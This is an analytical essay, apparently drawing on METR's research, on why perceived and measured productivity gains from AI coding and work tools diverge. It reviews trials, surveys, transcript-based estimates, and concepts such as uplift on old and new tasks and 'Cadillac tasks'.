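Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers in mid-2022 to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and paid them more the faster they finished. They randomly assigned who could use GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as the programmer typed. In each group, 35 people completed both the task and the survey. Those with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8% less than the 161 minutes the others took, or 2.26x the speed.

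Afterwards the Copilot users estimated that it had made them 35% more productive, so they seem to have underestimated their gain. Comparing the two percentages understates the error, because a 35% increase in productivity is 1.35x, far below the measured 2.26x. If the participants meant 35% less time, they were claiming 1.54x, which is still too low. An underestimate is likely but not certain, because the interval for the measured effect is very wide, from 21% to 89% less time. At the lower end the true gain would be 1.27x, and the participants would have slightly overestimated it.

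The programmers without Copilot watched a one-minute demonstration and estimated how much the tool would have helped them. Their average was 35%, the same as for those who had used it for an hour or more. Using Copilot did seem to make it more attractive. On average, the highest monthly price at which programmers would want to hear about its release was $27 for users and $17 for the others. Each programmer did the task only once, so the users had no unaided attempt of their own for comparison. METR's developers also barely changed their estimates after using AI.

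People's opinions of a tool can also improve without any detectable change in their output. *Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024) reports a three-week randomized trial of Copilot at a large software company, in which participants kept a short daily diary. Among those who received Copilot, agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61 on a five-point scale, and agreement that the tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Trust in the tools didn't change significantly, and neither did any of the automatically recorded measures, which covered code changes, pull requests and time spent programming.

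This study shouldn't be read as a second METR trial, because participants rated how much they liked the tool and how useful it was, and a person can find a tool useful for learning or for dull work without thinking it saves them time. The final sample had only 106 people, 35 of them new Copilot users. The researchers estimated that the study had a 6% chance of detecting an effect on code changes (its statistical power). About a quarter of the people in each randomized group hadn't followed their instructions to use AI or avoid it, and some participants hardly programmed during the three weeks. Copilot may have had an effect that the telemetry was too noisy to show.

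Developers distinguish between liking a tool and saving time with it when a survey asks about both. *Beyond the Commit* (2026), based on answers from nearly three thousand developers at one company, reports high satisfaction with coding assistants such as Copilot but relatively modest time savings.

The Hawaiian clinicians also estimated their time, and their estimates improved much more than the logged times did. Before the pilot, 25 of the 79 said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours, and afterwards only six did. In the logs, after-hours work fell from 27 to 24 minutes a day, which could be chance. Harvey and colleagues think the clinicians may have misjudged the saving. But the logs cover only the 45 heaviest users, and on weekdays they count only work before 7 a.m. or after 5:30 p.m. as after-hours. If a doctor saw the last patient before 4 p.m. and then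 spent less time on notes, the saving would be real, but the after-hours figure would miss it.

| Study | Felt or expected change | Measured change | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, one programming exercise | 35% more productive, estimated afterwards | 55.8% less time | Probably too low |
| METR's 2025 trial, familiar projects | 20% less time, estimated afterwards | 19% more time | Too high |
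| Yu and colleagues, very short tasks | 56% less time, predicted by a separate sample | 8% less time, not statistically significant | Too high |
| *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* | 86.5% of physicians felt a reduction | 22% less time on notes | Right direction on average, size unknown |
| Harvey and colleagues, medical scribe | Clinicians reporting 8 or more after-hours hours a week fell from 32% to 8% | 13% less after-hours work among heavy users, not statistically significant | Probably too high |

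*Evolving with AI* (2026), which studied developers' activity logs, again found perceived and recorded changes in the same direction. In its survey, 82.3% of respondents thought AI tools had increased their productivity. In the logs, the amount that AI users typed grew by 587 characters a month, compared with 75 for non-users. This only weakly supports the survey answers, because typing more isn't the same as saving time and the AI users may have differed from the non-users in other ways.

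### Whether people always overestimate

Across the wider literature on coding assistants, perceived results are more favourable than measured ones. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) classified 167 results from studies of developer productivity. Of the results based on perception, 71% were positive and 7% negative, compared with 55% and 14% of those based on objective measures. Wittig and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory because the two sets come from different tasks and partly from different studies, and some papers contributed several results. The wording of the questions may also explain part of the difference. A person who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may have noticed no change or a loss, and it is unclear which from the answer alone.

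People therefore err in both directions, although overestimates are more common in the studies that measured both actual and perceived time savings. The two programming trials suggest a possible reason. Measured speed with AI was 2.26x on the freelancers' web server and 0.84x on METR's mature projects, but felt speed was nearly the same, at 1.35x and 1.25x. If people mostly report a general belief that AI helps somewhat, they will overestimate its benefit where it helps little or does harm and underestimate it where it helps a lot.

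Two trials can't establish this, especially since they used tools from different years and asked different questions. The general belief also can't be a fixed number, since participants in *The efficiency-gain illusion* expected AI to more than double their speed on tasks where it barely helped. But if the pattern holds, a common belief makes survey averages for different kinds of work differ less than the true gains do, even though random error makes individual answers differ more.

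## Speed, value and work that would not otherwise be done

Two people with identical weeks and perfect memories can still report different gains from AI because they may interpret the question differently. One might estimate how much faster AI would make the work they did before they had it. Another might estimate how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. A manager might ignore time and estimate how much more useful the week's results were.

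METR distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the set of tasks a person would do if AI did not exist. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster AI makes the set of tasks the person chooses once AI is available, including any that don't involve AI. Uplift in value is how much more worthwhile output the person produces with AI, after rearranging their tasks to suit it.

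### One engineer, several correct answers

METR gives the example of a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing documents and pull requests. Without AI, each takes an hour, and the engineer completes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents. The engineer still spends four hours on each activity, so they now complete four documents and eight pull requests a day.

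The work that filled an eight-hour day before AI would take six hours with it, an uplift of 8/6, or 33%. The work done in an eight-hour day with AI would take 12 hours by hand, an uplift of 12/8, or 50%. METR assumes that value equals the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so a large number of either is worth little without some of the other. Under that assumption, the value of a day's work rises by 41%.

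The three figures diverge when AI speeds up one activity much more than the other. In METR's more extreme example, a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, while a document takes an hour with or without AI.

| | Pull requests twice as fast | Pull requests five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Day without AI | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 0.8 pull requests |
| Day with AI | 4 documents, 8 pull requests | 4 documents, 4 pull requests |
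| Uplift on old tasks | 8 h / 6 h = 1.33x (+33%) | 8 h / 4.8 h = 1.67x (+67%) |
| Uplift in value | 5.66 / 4 = 1.41x (+41%) | 4 / 1.79 = 2.24x (+124%) |
| Uplift on new tasks | 12 h / 8 h = 1.5x (+50%) | 24 h / 8 h = 3x (+200%) |

In the extreme case, the engineer could truthfully tell one survey "1.7x" and another "3x" on the same afternoon.

### Why value falls in between

The uplift in value lies between the other two figures because the engineer could have produced a different mix of work and chose not to. In the milder case, the old day's work takes six hours with AI, so in eight hours the engineer could produce a third more of everything, or about 5.3 documents and 5.3 pull requests, which would be worth a third more than the old output. The engineer prefers to produce four documents and eight pull requests, which must therefore be worth at least as much, so the uplift in value is at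 least 1.33x.

The new output is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the old. Producing it by hand would take 12 hours, so in an eight-hour day without AI the engineer could have produced two thirds of it. The engineer wrote four documents and four pull requests instead, so that old output must have been worth at least two thirds as much as the new.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove the result for any number of tasks. If t⁰ and t¹ are the times a task takes without and with AI, x⁰ and x¹ are how many of that task the person completes in each case, and u⁰ and u¹ are the values of everything they produce, then

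Σt⁰x⁰ / Σt¹x⁰ ≤ u¹/u⁰ ≤ Σt⁰x¹ / Σt¹x¹

where each sum runs over all the tasks. Economists have used the same inequality since the 1920s to work out how much better off shoppers are when some prices fall. Here, hours take the place of money.

The proof assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value. If they are wrong about where AI helps, the order can change. Suppose AI halves the time for documents and does nothing for pull requests, but the engineer believes the opposite and moves two hours a day from documents to pull requests. The day now produces four documents and six pull requests. Uplift on old tasks is still 1.33x, but uplift on new tasks is 1.25x and uplift in value, by the same square-root formula, is only 1.22x. People judge time savings badly, so this could well happen. People may also use an agent on a task where it is slow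 today because they want to learn how to use it or because they enjoy it.

The inequality also depends on value growing in proportion to output. If a team has little use for a third more of everything, the uplift in value can fall below the uplift on old tasks. Cunningham and Whitfill therefore also define value in terms of time, as how much longer a person would need without AI to deliver equally valuable work. If people choose their tasks well, that figure can't exceed the uplift on new tasks even when extra output is worth less and less, because a person could always deliver the same value by repeating the same tasks by hand. They could usually do it faster by skipping whatever wasn't worth doing by hand.

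### Cadillac tasks

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that is worth doing only because AI has made it quick. The term comes from *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026), which compares AI to a change that cuts the price of a Cadillac to that of a Toyota while other cars' prices stay the same. Someone who switches to a Cadillac as a result gains something, but much less than the old difference in price, which they had never been willing to pay.

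His own example is reading up on research. If he spends five minutes a day having ChatGPT write literature reviews that would have taken him eight hours, he seems to do 16 hours' work in an eight-hour day. But he would never have spent eight hours a day on literature reviews, and he puts his real gain at much less than a doubling. *Formal Uplift* describes a similar case. One of its two writers began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Work that would have taken him months now took minutes, but he had built almost no apps before, which suggests they weren't worth much to him.

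The distortion can be large. Suppose a programmer who works 2,000 hours a year now builds ten small apps, each of which takes one hour with an agent and would take 100 by hand. The programmer would have skipped any app that took more than three hours. By hand, the year's work would have taken 2,990 hours, so uplift on new tasks is about 1.5x. But the ten apps are worth at most 30 hours and took 10 to build, so they add at most 20 hours of value to the year, or 1%. Uplift on old tasks is exactly 1x, because the programmer built no apps before using the agent.

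Cadillac tasks can still have value. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who has estimated uplift at Anthropic from the amount of code its staff produce, lists some from his own workplace, including a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, a web page for watching long-running agents, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for the sake of one check. He reasons that most of his colleagues write such code less than 25 times as fast with AI. If they choose to spend an hour on it, the result should be worth at least an hour of their core work, so code that would have taken an hour by hand is worth at least a twenty-fifth of an hour of core work. It must also be worth less than a full hour of core work, because nobody wrote it by hand before. For someone who is 25 times as fast, the true gain during that hour could therefore be anything from nothing to nearly 25x.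 Kwa also allows that people may write some of this code because it's fun, in which case an hour spent on it could be worth less than an hour of core work.

These distinctions explain much of why Staltz and Collinsworth drew opposite conclusions from similar experiences. Staltz's 7.63x is much closer to an uplift on new tasks, while Collinsworth was judging uplift in value.

### Asking the same people about speed and value

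Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers about both speed and value to test how much the choice of question affects the answers. The group included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years, using AI for programming for 19 months and using coding agents for seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

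METR found the participants through GitHub, university and conference directories, the social network X, its own staff and their acquaintances. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, though its staff and their contacts were much more likely to respond. It paid about 70% of the participants an average of $200. The answers therefore come from people willing to fill in a long questionnaire about AI, and can't be treated as typical of technical workers.

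To measure speed, METR asked how much longer people's tasks would have taken without AI. It asked about value in three ways, defining it broadly as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". Respondents estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. They also estimated how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, their team would have to hire to replace them, and what fraction of the value they could have delivered without AI.

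The median answer for speed was 3x, while the medians for value ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Since the same people answered both questions, the difference can't come from their jobs, tools or skill. Treating the 3x as a measure of value would overstate the median value estimate by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1.

METR expected reported speed gains to exceed value gains, because people do more of the tasks that AI makes faster, but it expected a bigger gap than it found. It gives the example of an academic who spends a tenth of the week making a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. With no gain on anything else, that person's speed uplift is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x. The gap may have been smaller than expected because fewer people do such work than METR thought, or because some respondents were also thinking of speed when they answered the value questions.

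Answers to the three value questions also differed from each other. Someone who would have needed two months without AI to match last month's work should say that they could have delivered half the value without it, but the answers to these two questions implied noticeably different gains. METR expected people to give higher numbers when asked how many copies of themselves they would have needed than when asked how many months, because splitting work between several people takes extra effort, but the answers showed no clear sign of this. Wording alone can evidently change a median substantially, even among questions designed to measure the same thing.

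METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3x in March 2025, reported 2x for March 2026 and expected 2.5x in March 2027. METR notes that 1.3x fits what developers believed at the time, and it matches the speedup that participants in its 2025 trial forecast for their own tasks. But those participants were slower with AI, so the match shows only that people remember their old beliefs fairly well or still hold them.

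### Checking the answers

METR gave each respondent points for contradictory answers. A respondent got three points for saying that AI had raised their speed but clearly lowered the value of their work, or the reverse, and one point if their answers about months and copies differed by a factor of three. METR excluded the ten of the original 359 respondents who had more than five points. About a third had none. The most common problem was a division of working time that added up to at least 150% of the week. Most of the main results stay the same with a stricter or looser limit, but the median for speed can change.

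These checks can catch careless answers but can't show whether careful ones are right. Someone who wrongly believes AI has doubled the value of their work can still answer every question consistently. METR also asked what people would give up to keep AI for a month, and the median respondent said 29% of their salary. METR considers this weak evidence of large gains. It had to use Claude to estimate people's salaries from their employer and location, some people offered more than their entire estimated pay, and most of the value of an employee's extra work goes to the employer.

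METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group it examined. They know about the 2025 trial, so they may have corrected, or overcorrected, for people's tendency to overestimate. Their work might also suit AI less well, or leave them less room to switch to tasks where AI helps a lot. METR leans slightly towards thinking its staff are closer to the truth, which would mean the other groups' estimates are too high.

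METR reviewed the work descriptions of the seven people who gave at least 10x on two or more of the value questions, and found no case in which a tenfold gain in value was clearly real. It could see public results from two of them, and is confident that both had overstated their gains. Two more described agents doing things that METR doubted the agents could do. One seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of useful work, but METR thought this was a gain in speed or quantity more than in value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge. The review was informal, and the researchers were already sceptical.

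### Estimates from transcripts and code

Researchers can avoid relying on people's memories by examining records of their work with AI and asking a language model how long the same work would have taken by hand. But these records contain only tasks that people chose when AI was available, so at best the estimates measure how much AI speeds up those tasks. The estimates also often leave out the parts of the job that people did without AI.

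METR estimated time savings from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. One model summarised each session, and another estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed for the parts that succeeded, ignoring failed attempts and time spent setting up agents. METR measured the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted only once, even if the person was using several agents.

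| Staff member | Estimated time saving factor | Average number of main agents running | Hours a day with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11.6x | 2.3 | 11.3 |
| B | 6.3x | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| C | 5.1x | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| D | 3.9x | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| E | 3.3x | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| F | 3.2x | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| G | 2.1x | 1.1 | 1.3 |

METR gives the range as about 1.5x to 13x, allowing for uncertainty. The factors apply only to the hours in the last column. If G works eight hours a day and AI makes no difference to the other 6.7 hours, a factor of 2.1x for 1.3 hours gives an uplift of only about 1.2x for the whole day. B's whole-day uplift would be about 3.7x on the same assumptions.

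Even these lower figures measure time, not value. When one staff member looked back at eight pull requests, about three and a half were work that nobody would have done without AI, and these made up 47% of the estimated time by hand. If they were worthless, a factor of 6x would shrink to about 3.2x in value, though the work was presumably worth something. The most extreme session had a factor of 196x. The user typed two messages, and the agent compared 23 software tools against a specification, which the model estimated would take a person 13 hours. A person working by hand might well have compared three or four and stopped.

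The model's time estimates also seem to be too long. METR compared them with 34 estimates by its staff. The two typically agreed within a factor of two or three, but the model's were usually higher. Specialists are often faster than the generic engineer assumed in its estimates, and the model sometimes counted a task as done when the user had given up without saying so. METR also asked several of the staff how many times faster Claude Code had made that day's tasks, and every answer was below the estimate from the transcripts. METR may count only ten minutes of work when someone types a request and then reads the result for half an hour, which could add to the difference.

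METR calls its figures a soft upper bound because some errors could make them too low. A person might gain even more from AI outside Claude Code, though METR doubts that these seven did. Running several agents at once may also make people more productive in a way that trials miss when developers do one task at a time. Staff member A often had ten or more sessions open and let agents work alone for an hour or more while he started others. But people who can start another task with almost no effort will probably start some that matter less.

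Epoch AI, an AI research group, applied a similar method to finished code. It examined 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three language models estimate how long each merged pull request would have taken by hand, then totaled the hours for each person on each day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of contributors' active days contained more than 24 hours of estimated work, which nobody could have done unaided. The share was 2% a year earlier, but that was only about two days out of 101. It was close to 1% in the second half of 2025, which had many more active days, so the rise since then is unlikely to be chance.

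The size of the gain is much less certain than the rise. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest, and an error of that size can easily move a day above or below the 24-hour threshold. Epoch AI also had to use time stamps to guess which days people had worked on each change. If someone spent four days on a change but saved it only on the last, all the hours would be counted on that day.

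Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The models estimated the time needed to reproduce the exact code the engineers merged, and agents may write more code than a person would for the same purpose. In data from METR's 2025 trial, Kwa found that developers added 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per finished task when they could use AI. Epoch AI's estimates include the time to write such extra lines, even though a person working by hand wouldn't have needed to type them.

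### From chats to whole jobs

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory, extends this kind of estimate from programming to the whole economy. They had Claude read 100,000 chats and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long the user had spent on it. Claude estimated that the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and that using AI saved 80% of that time, a 5x speedup. By its estimates, one set of lesson-planning tasks went from 4.5 hours to 11 minutes.

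They then matched the chats to O*NET, a US catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and calculated that AI of that generation could raise labour productivity by 1.8% a year for ten years. METR restates this as a total gain of roughly 17%, which comes from applying the 5x figure to the 11% of work, weighted by wages, for which people regularly used Claude.

The result depends on how people rearrange their time. If AI makes a share s of a person's work β times as fast, the standard formula for the change in total output is

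output with AI / output without AI = ((1 − s) + s·β^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1))

where ε, the elasticity of substitution, describes how readily people replace other work with the work that has become faster. At ε = 0, each kind of work is useless without a fixed amount of the other. At ε = 1, the formula reduces to β^s and people keep dividing their time as before, which is what Tamkin and McCrory assume. Cunningham works out the gain when AI makes 10% of a person's work five times as fast, and it matters a great deal whether that 10% was measured before or after the person started using AI.

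| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if the work took 10% of time before AI | Gain if it takes 10% of time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40% | 8.7% |

O*NET lists jobs roughly as they were before AI, so the left-hand column applies. The true gain would be larger than Tamkin and McCrory's figure if people moved much of their time to the faster tasks, but METR argues that the figure is more likely to be too high, because the 5x comes from the particular requests people bring to Claude, while the 11% covers whole categories of work.

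O*NET, for example, has a single category for preparing reports and memos. Suppose an office worker spends four hours a week on it, with 15 minutes for a simple memo and the rest for difficult reports that AI can't help with. Claude makes the memo five times as fast, which saves 12 minutes a week. The worker may then ask for many more memos and still spend four hours on the category. The chats would correctly show a 5x gain on memos, but the calculation would apply it to all four hours. If workers switch enough of their time to tasks that AI speeds up, as METR points out, a huge speedup in the chats can come with almost no gain in value.

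Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge several of the problems. The chats don't show the time people spend checking or finishing Claude's work afterward, and people probably use Claude for the tasks where they expect it to help most. They tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times and found a rank correlation of 0.44, not far below the 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That supports using Claude to tell long tasks from short ones, at least in software. But the test covered only how long tasks take people, not whether anyone would have done them without AI. They also assume no gain on tasks that don't appear in the chats and no improvement in AI over the ten years, and both assumptions lower the figure.

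If researchers give everyone the same task, a shift to easier or less useful work can't raise the measured speedup. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing AI model. METR randomly assigned them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup. That figure compares two models, and the gain over working without AI could be much larger.

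## Differences in tasks and working conditions

Some of the disagreement between self-reports reflects real differences in productivity gains, because AI helps far more with some work than with other work. One programmer may be building a small web application from scratch while another repairs a twenty-year-old payment system. Even if they use the same agent equally well, judge their time accurately and understand the question the same way, they can truthfully report very different gains.

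### What makes a task suitable for AI

Handing a task to AI saves time only if describing the task and checking the result take less time than the work they replace. Let H be the minutes a task takes by hand, d the minutes needed to describe it, c the minutes needed to check the result, and p the chance that the result is good enough to keep. If it isn't, the worker discards it and does the task by hand. The average time with AI is then

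d + c + (1 − p)·H

so AI saves time whenever d + c is less than p·H.

Suppose an hour-long task in a new prototype takes five minutes to describe and five to check, and the AI succeeds 90% of the time. If the person redoes failed tasks by hand, the average time with AI is 16 minutes, an uplift of 3.75x. In a mature library, an hour-long task might take ten minutes to describe and 15 to check, with a 40% success rate. The average is then 61 minutes, an uplift of 0.98x. These inputs are invented, and the calculation is simplified, because people often repair flawed output instead of starting over, and an agent can work while they do something else. Still, moderate differences in each input can together determine whether AI gives a large gain or none.

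The age and size of a project affect how likely AI is to succeed at a task and how long its work takes to check. A new project has few conventions to follow and little existing code to break, while a change of a few lines in a large, old one may depend on dozens of other files. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that set out to double its developers' output with AI, and finds that the gain in pull requests came mostly from newer repositories and was barely present in legacy ones. Age may not fully explain this difference, because developers there chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, and newer repositories may also attract easier work. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), experiments in which one developer writes new code still dominate the research, so published results may overstate the gains for people who maintain old systems.

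A task with a clear specification is quicker to describe to an AI. When the hard part is deciding what to build, AI can write code for each idea, but someone still has to choose which idea to use. How easily the work can be checked matters just as much. Automated tests can check a function in seconds, while a market analysis may take nearly as long to check as to write.

When AI output fails, common reasons are that the task depends on unwritten knowledge or has strict quality standards. In *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026), 13 of 57 survey respondents reported little or no gain. They said that the assistant could produce boilerplate, the routine code that many programs share, but not custom or complex logic, and that its code could contain errors, leave out important features or ignore the codebase's standard practices. An assistant can't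 follow an unwritten rule unless the worker explains it, which takes time. Code that is fine for a private script may be unacceptable in a library that thousands of programs use.

### Trials from before coding agents

The largest randomized trials of AI at work used tools that are now obsolete, so they are poor guides to the size of today's gains. They still help show how much gains depend on the task.

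*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each firm gave randomly chosen developers earlier access to GitHub Copilot, which in 2022 and 2023 only completed code as they typed. The main outcome was the number of pull requests each developer completed per week.

Many developers ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminders months later raised the share to 42.5%. Comparing the groups directly would therefore have understated the effect on people who used the tool. Cui and colleagues essentially divided the difference in output by the difference in use. If an invitation raises use by 40 percentage points and average output by 10%, the effect on people who used the tool because of it is 10% /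 0.4, or 25%. This division also magnifies random error.

| Firm | Experiment | Developers | Change in weekly pull requests | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022–April 2023 | 1,746 | 27% more | 2% to 53% more |
| Accenture | July–December 2023 | 320 | 18% more | 19% fewer to 55% more |
| Electronics manufacturer | September–October 2023 | 3,054 | 54% more | 30% fewer to 138% more |
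| Combined analysis | | 4,867 | 26% more | 6% to 46% more |

Chance could explain all of the large differences between the three firms' estimates, because the intervals overlap so much. Pull requests are a noisy measure, since developers at Microsoft completed none in about 63% of weeks. Accenture abandoned another experiment after a layoff affected 42% of the participants. Its estimate was 39% fewer pull requests, again with a very wide interval, and including it would lower the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

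These experiments averaged over whatever work people happened to have, but a trial at Google gave every participant the same task. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which took place in the summer of 2024. It asked 96 of the company's engineers to extend ten files of unfamiliar code so that the code would record messages from a fictional product. The engineers had to find their way around Google's internal systems, write and edit code, and update its tests, and they were finished when all the tests passed. A randomly chosen half used three AI features, which completed code, adapted pasted code to its new surroundings and turned written instructions into edits.

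Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, and those without it took 114. After adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and previous use of AI, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time by 21%, making engineers 1.27x as fast. The 95% interval runs from 40% less time to 3% more, so it just includes no effect, although the unadjusted difference was statistically significant. The interval is wide because the engineers' times varied so much, from about four minutes to four and a half hours.

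Paradis and colleagues at Google started from the web-server exercise in which Peng and colleagues measured a 55.8% saving, but looked for a task closer to their engineers' normal work. They think their smaller saving is more likely due to the participants than to the more realistic task, because Peng and colleagues had recruited freelancers with much more varied experience. The larger figure became far better known, and *Vibe Coding* (2026) calls it the most-repeated productivity number in the literature it reviewed.

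Developers in METR's 2025 trial also worked in large codebases with their own conventions, but they had known their projects for years and were slower with AI. Google's engineers were new to the code and were probably faster. In another controlled experiment, *Echoes of AI* (2025), many participants didn't know the programming tools they had to use. AI shortened the median completion time by 30.7%, partly by helping them get started. One possible explanation is that AI saves people from having to look things up, which helps less when they already know the code. The trials also differed in their tools, participants and rules, so the comparison is only suggestive, but METR found the same tendency when comparing its own tasks.

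*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, reports the trial that best isolates the effect of the task. It tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. *Organization Science* published the paper in March 2026, but the study dates from when generative AI had been public for less than a year (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026). Participants worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Some had to develop a product and plan its launch, in 18 smaller tasks. Others had to combine a spreadsheet with interviews to solve a business case that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong.

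According to Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), consultants with AI completed 12.2% more of the product tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. On the business case, 84.5% of those without AI got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two AI groups, an average difference of 19 percentage points. If the consultants were spread evenly across the tasks and groups, the 95% interval for that difference is roughly 11 to 28 points.

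The same model therefore made comparable people better at one kind of consulting work and worse at another. Measuring only how long the work took could have missed the harm. If both groups had spent equally long on the business case, the AI users would have produced only 0.77 times as many correct answers per hour as the other group, so they would have needed to work about 1.3 times as fast to match it. But because the researchers chose a case that GPT-4 would fail, the trial doesn't measure how often such tasks come up in real consulting, and a 2026 model might well solve this one.

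### Coding agents in ordinary work

The main studies of coding agents in ordinary work follow people or companies before and after they adopt the tools and compare them with others. Because the tools aren't assigned at random, it is harder to separate the agent's effect from everything else that changed.

Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises a 2025 paper by Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago on the effects of Cursor's agent, released in November 2024. Sarkar compared changes at 24 organisations that had access to Cursor with changes at eight that didn't. After the agent became the default way of generating code, weekly merges (code changes accepted into a project) rose by 39% at the organisations with access, relative to those without it. The share of code changes that developers later reversed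 didn't change significantly over the next six months.

The calculation assumes that without the agent, merges would have followed the same trend in both groups. With only eight organisations for comparison, a hiring freeze or a big product launch at one or two of them could noticeably shift the result. Still, the data come from companies' ordinary work, and merged code is better evidence of finished work than generated code.

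The work people gave the agent may explain some of the gain. LeadDev reports that nearly two thirds of first messages asked it to implement code. The study's sample prompts include reorganising large files, adding documentation, drafting test plans and running tests, which LeadDev describes as maintenance that often lingers in backlogs. Much of this work is easy to specify and check. Some of it may have been Cadillac tasks, so the gain in value could be well below 39%. Developers who had the agent make a plan before writing code also kept more of its code, perhaps because planning made the specification clearer or because these developers were more skilled.

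Better models also change which tasks people hand over. In a follow-up with Sarkar, Melas-Kyriazi of Cursor examined developers at 500 companies between July 2025 and March 2026, a period in which Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports that weekly messages per user rose by 44%, with the increase concentrated in more complex tasks. More messages don't necessarily mean more output, but a developer who tried an agent on difficult work in early 2025 and gave up may now be basing their report on a task that newer agents can do.

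At the company that wanted to double output, pull requests per developer had nearly doubled by April 2026, ten months after the announcement. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* estimates that a developer's pull requests rose by about 12% when they started using AI and reached 1.5x as they used it more. A developer there who worked mainly on a legacy system could have accurately reported almost no gain, while a colleague on a new system accurately reported a large one.

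### What the outcome measures miss

The apparent gain also depends on what researchers count. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each adopter of an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. The table gives their estimates for 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

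| Weekly outcome | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% more | 741% more |
| Files changed | 51% more | 187% more |
| Commits | 36% more | 109% more |
| Pull requests | 11% more | 65% more |
| Projects contributed to | 14% more | 26% more |
| Software releases | 10% more | 20% more |

A developer with these average gains could report that agents had increased their output to 8.4x if they counted lines of code, or 1.2x if they counted releases. Staltz's 7.63x was also based on lines of code, so the increase in finished software could have been much smaller.

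The percentages are averages of each developer's own change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 200. Agents raised commits by 62% among the most active quarter of developers, compared with 217% among the least active. Some of the rise may also come from people adopting a new tool just as they begin a busy period. To test this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Docker itself may have caused some of that rise, so they treat 23% as the most that busy periods could contribute.

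Google's trial measured time only until the engineer's last activity in the code editor, so it excluded time spent later on reviewing or maintaining the code. In repeating its trial, METR found that recorded times also become unreliable when developers run several agents at once.

Pull requests are closer to finished work, but they vary in size. If a programmer starts submitting each feature as three small requests instead of one large one, the count triples although the features are the same. The count also depends on whether researchers include every request that developers open or only those that projects merge, though unmerged requests still take up reviewers' time. In data from June 2026, Cursor found that longer conversations with its agents were more likely to produce a pull request, but projects merged only 59% of those requests, compared with 67% of those from shorter conversations.

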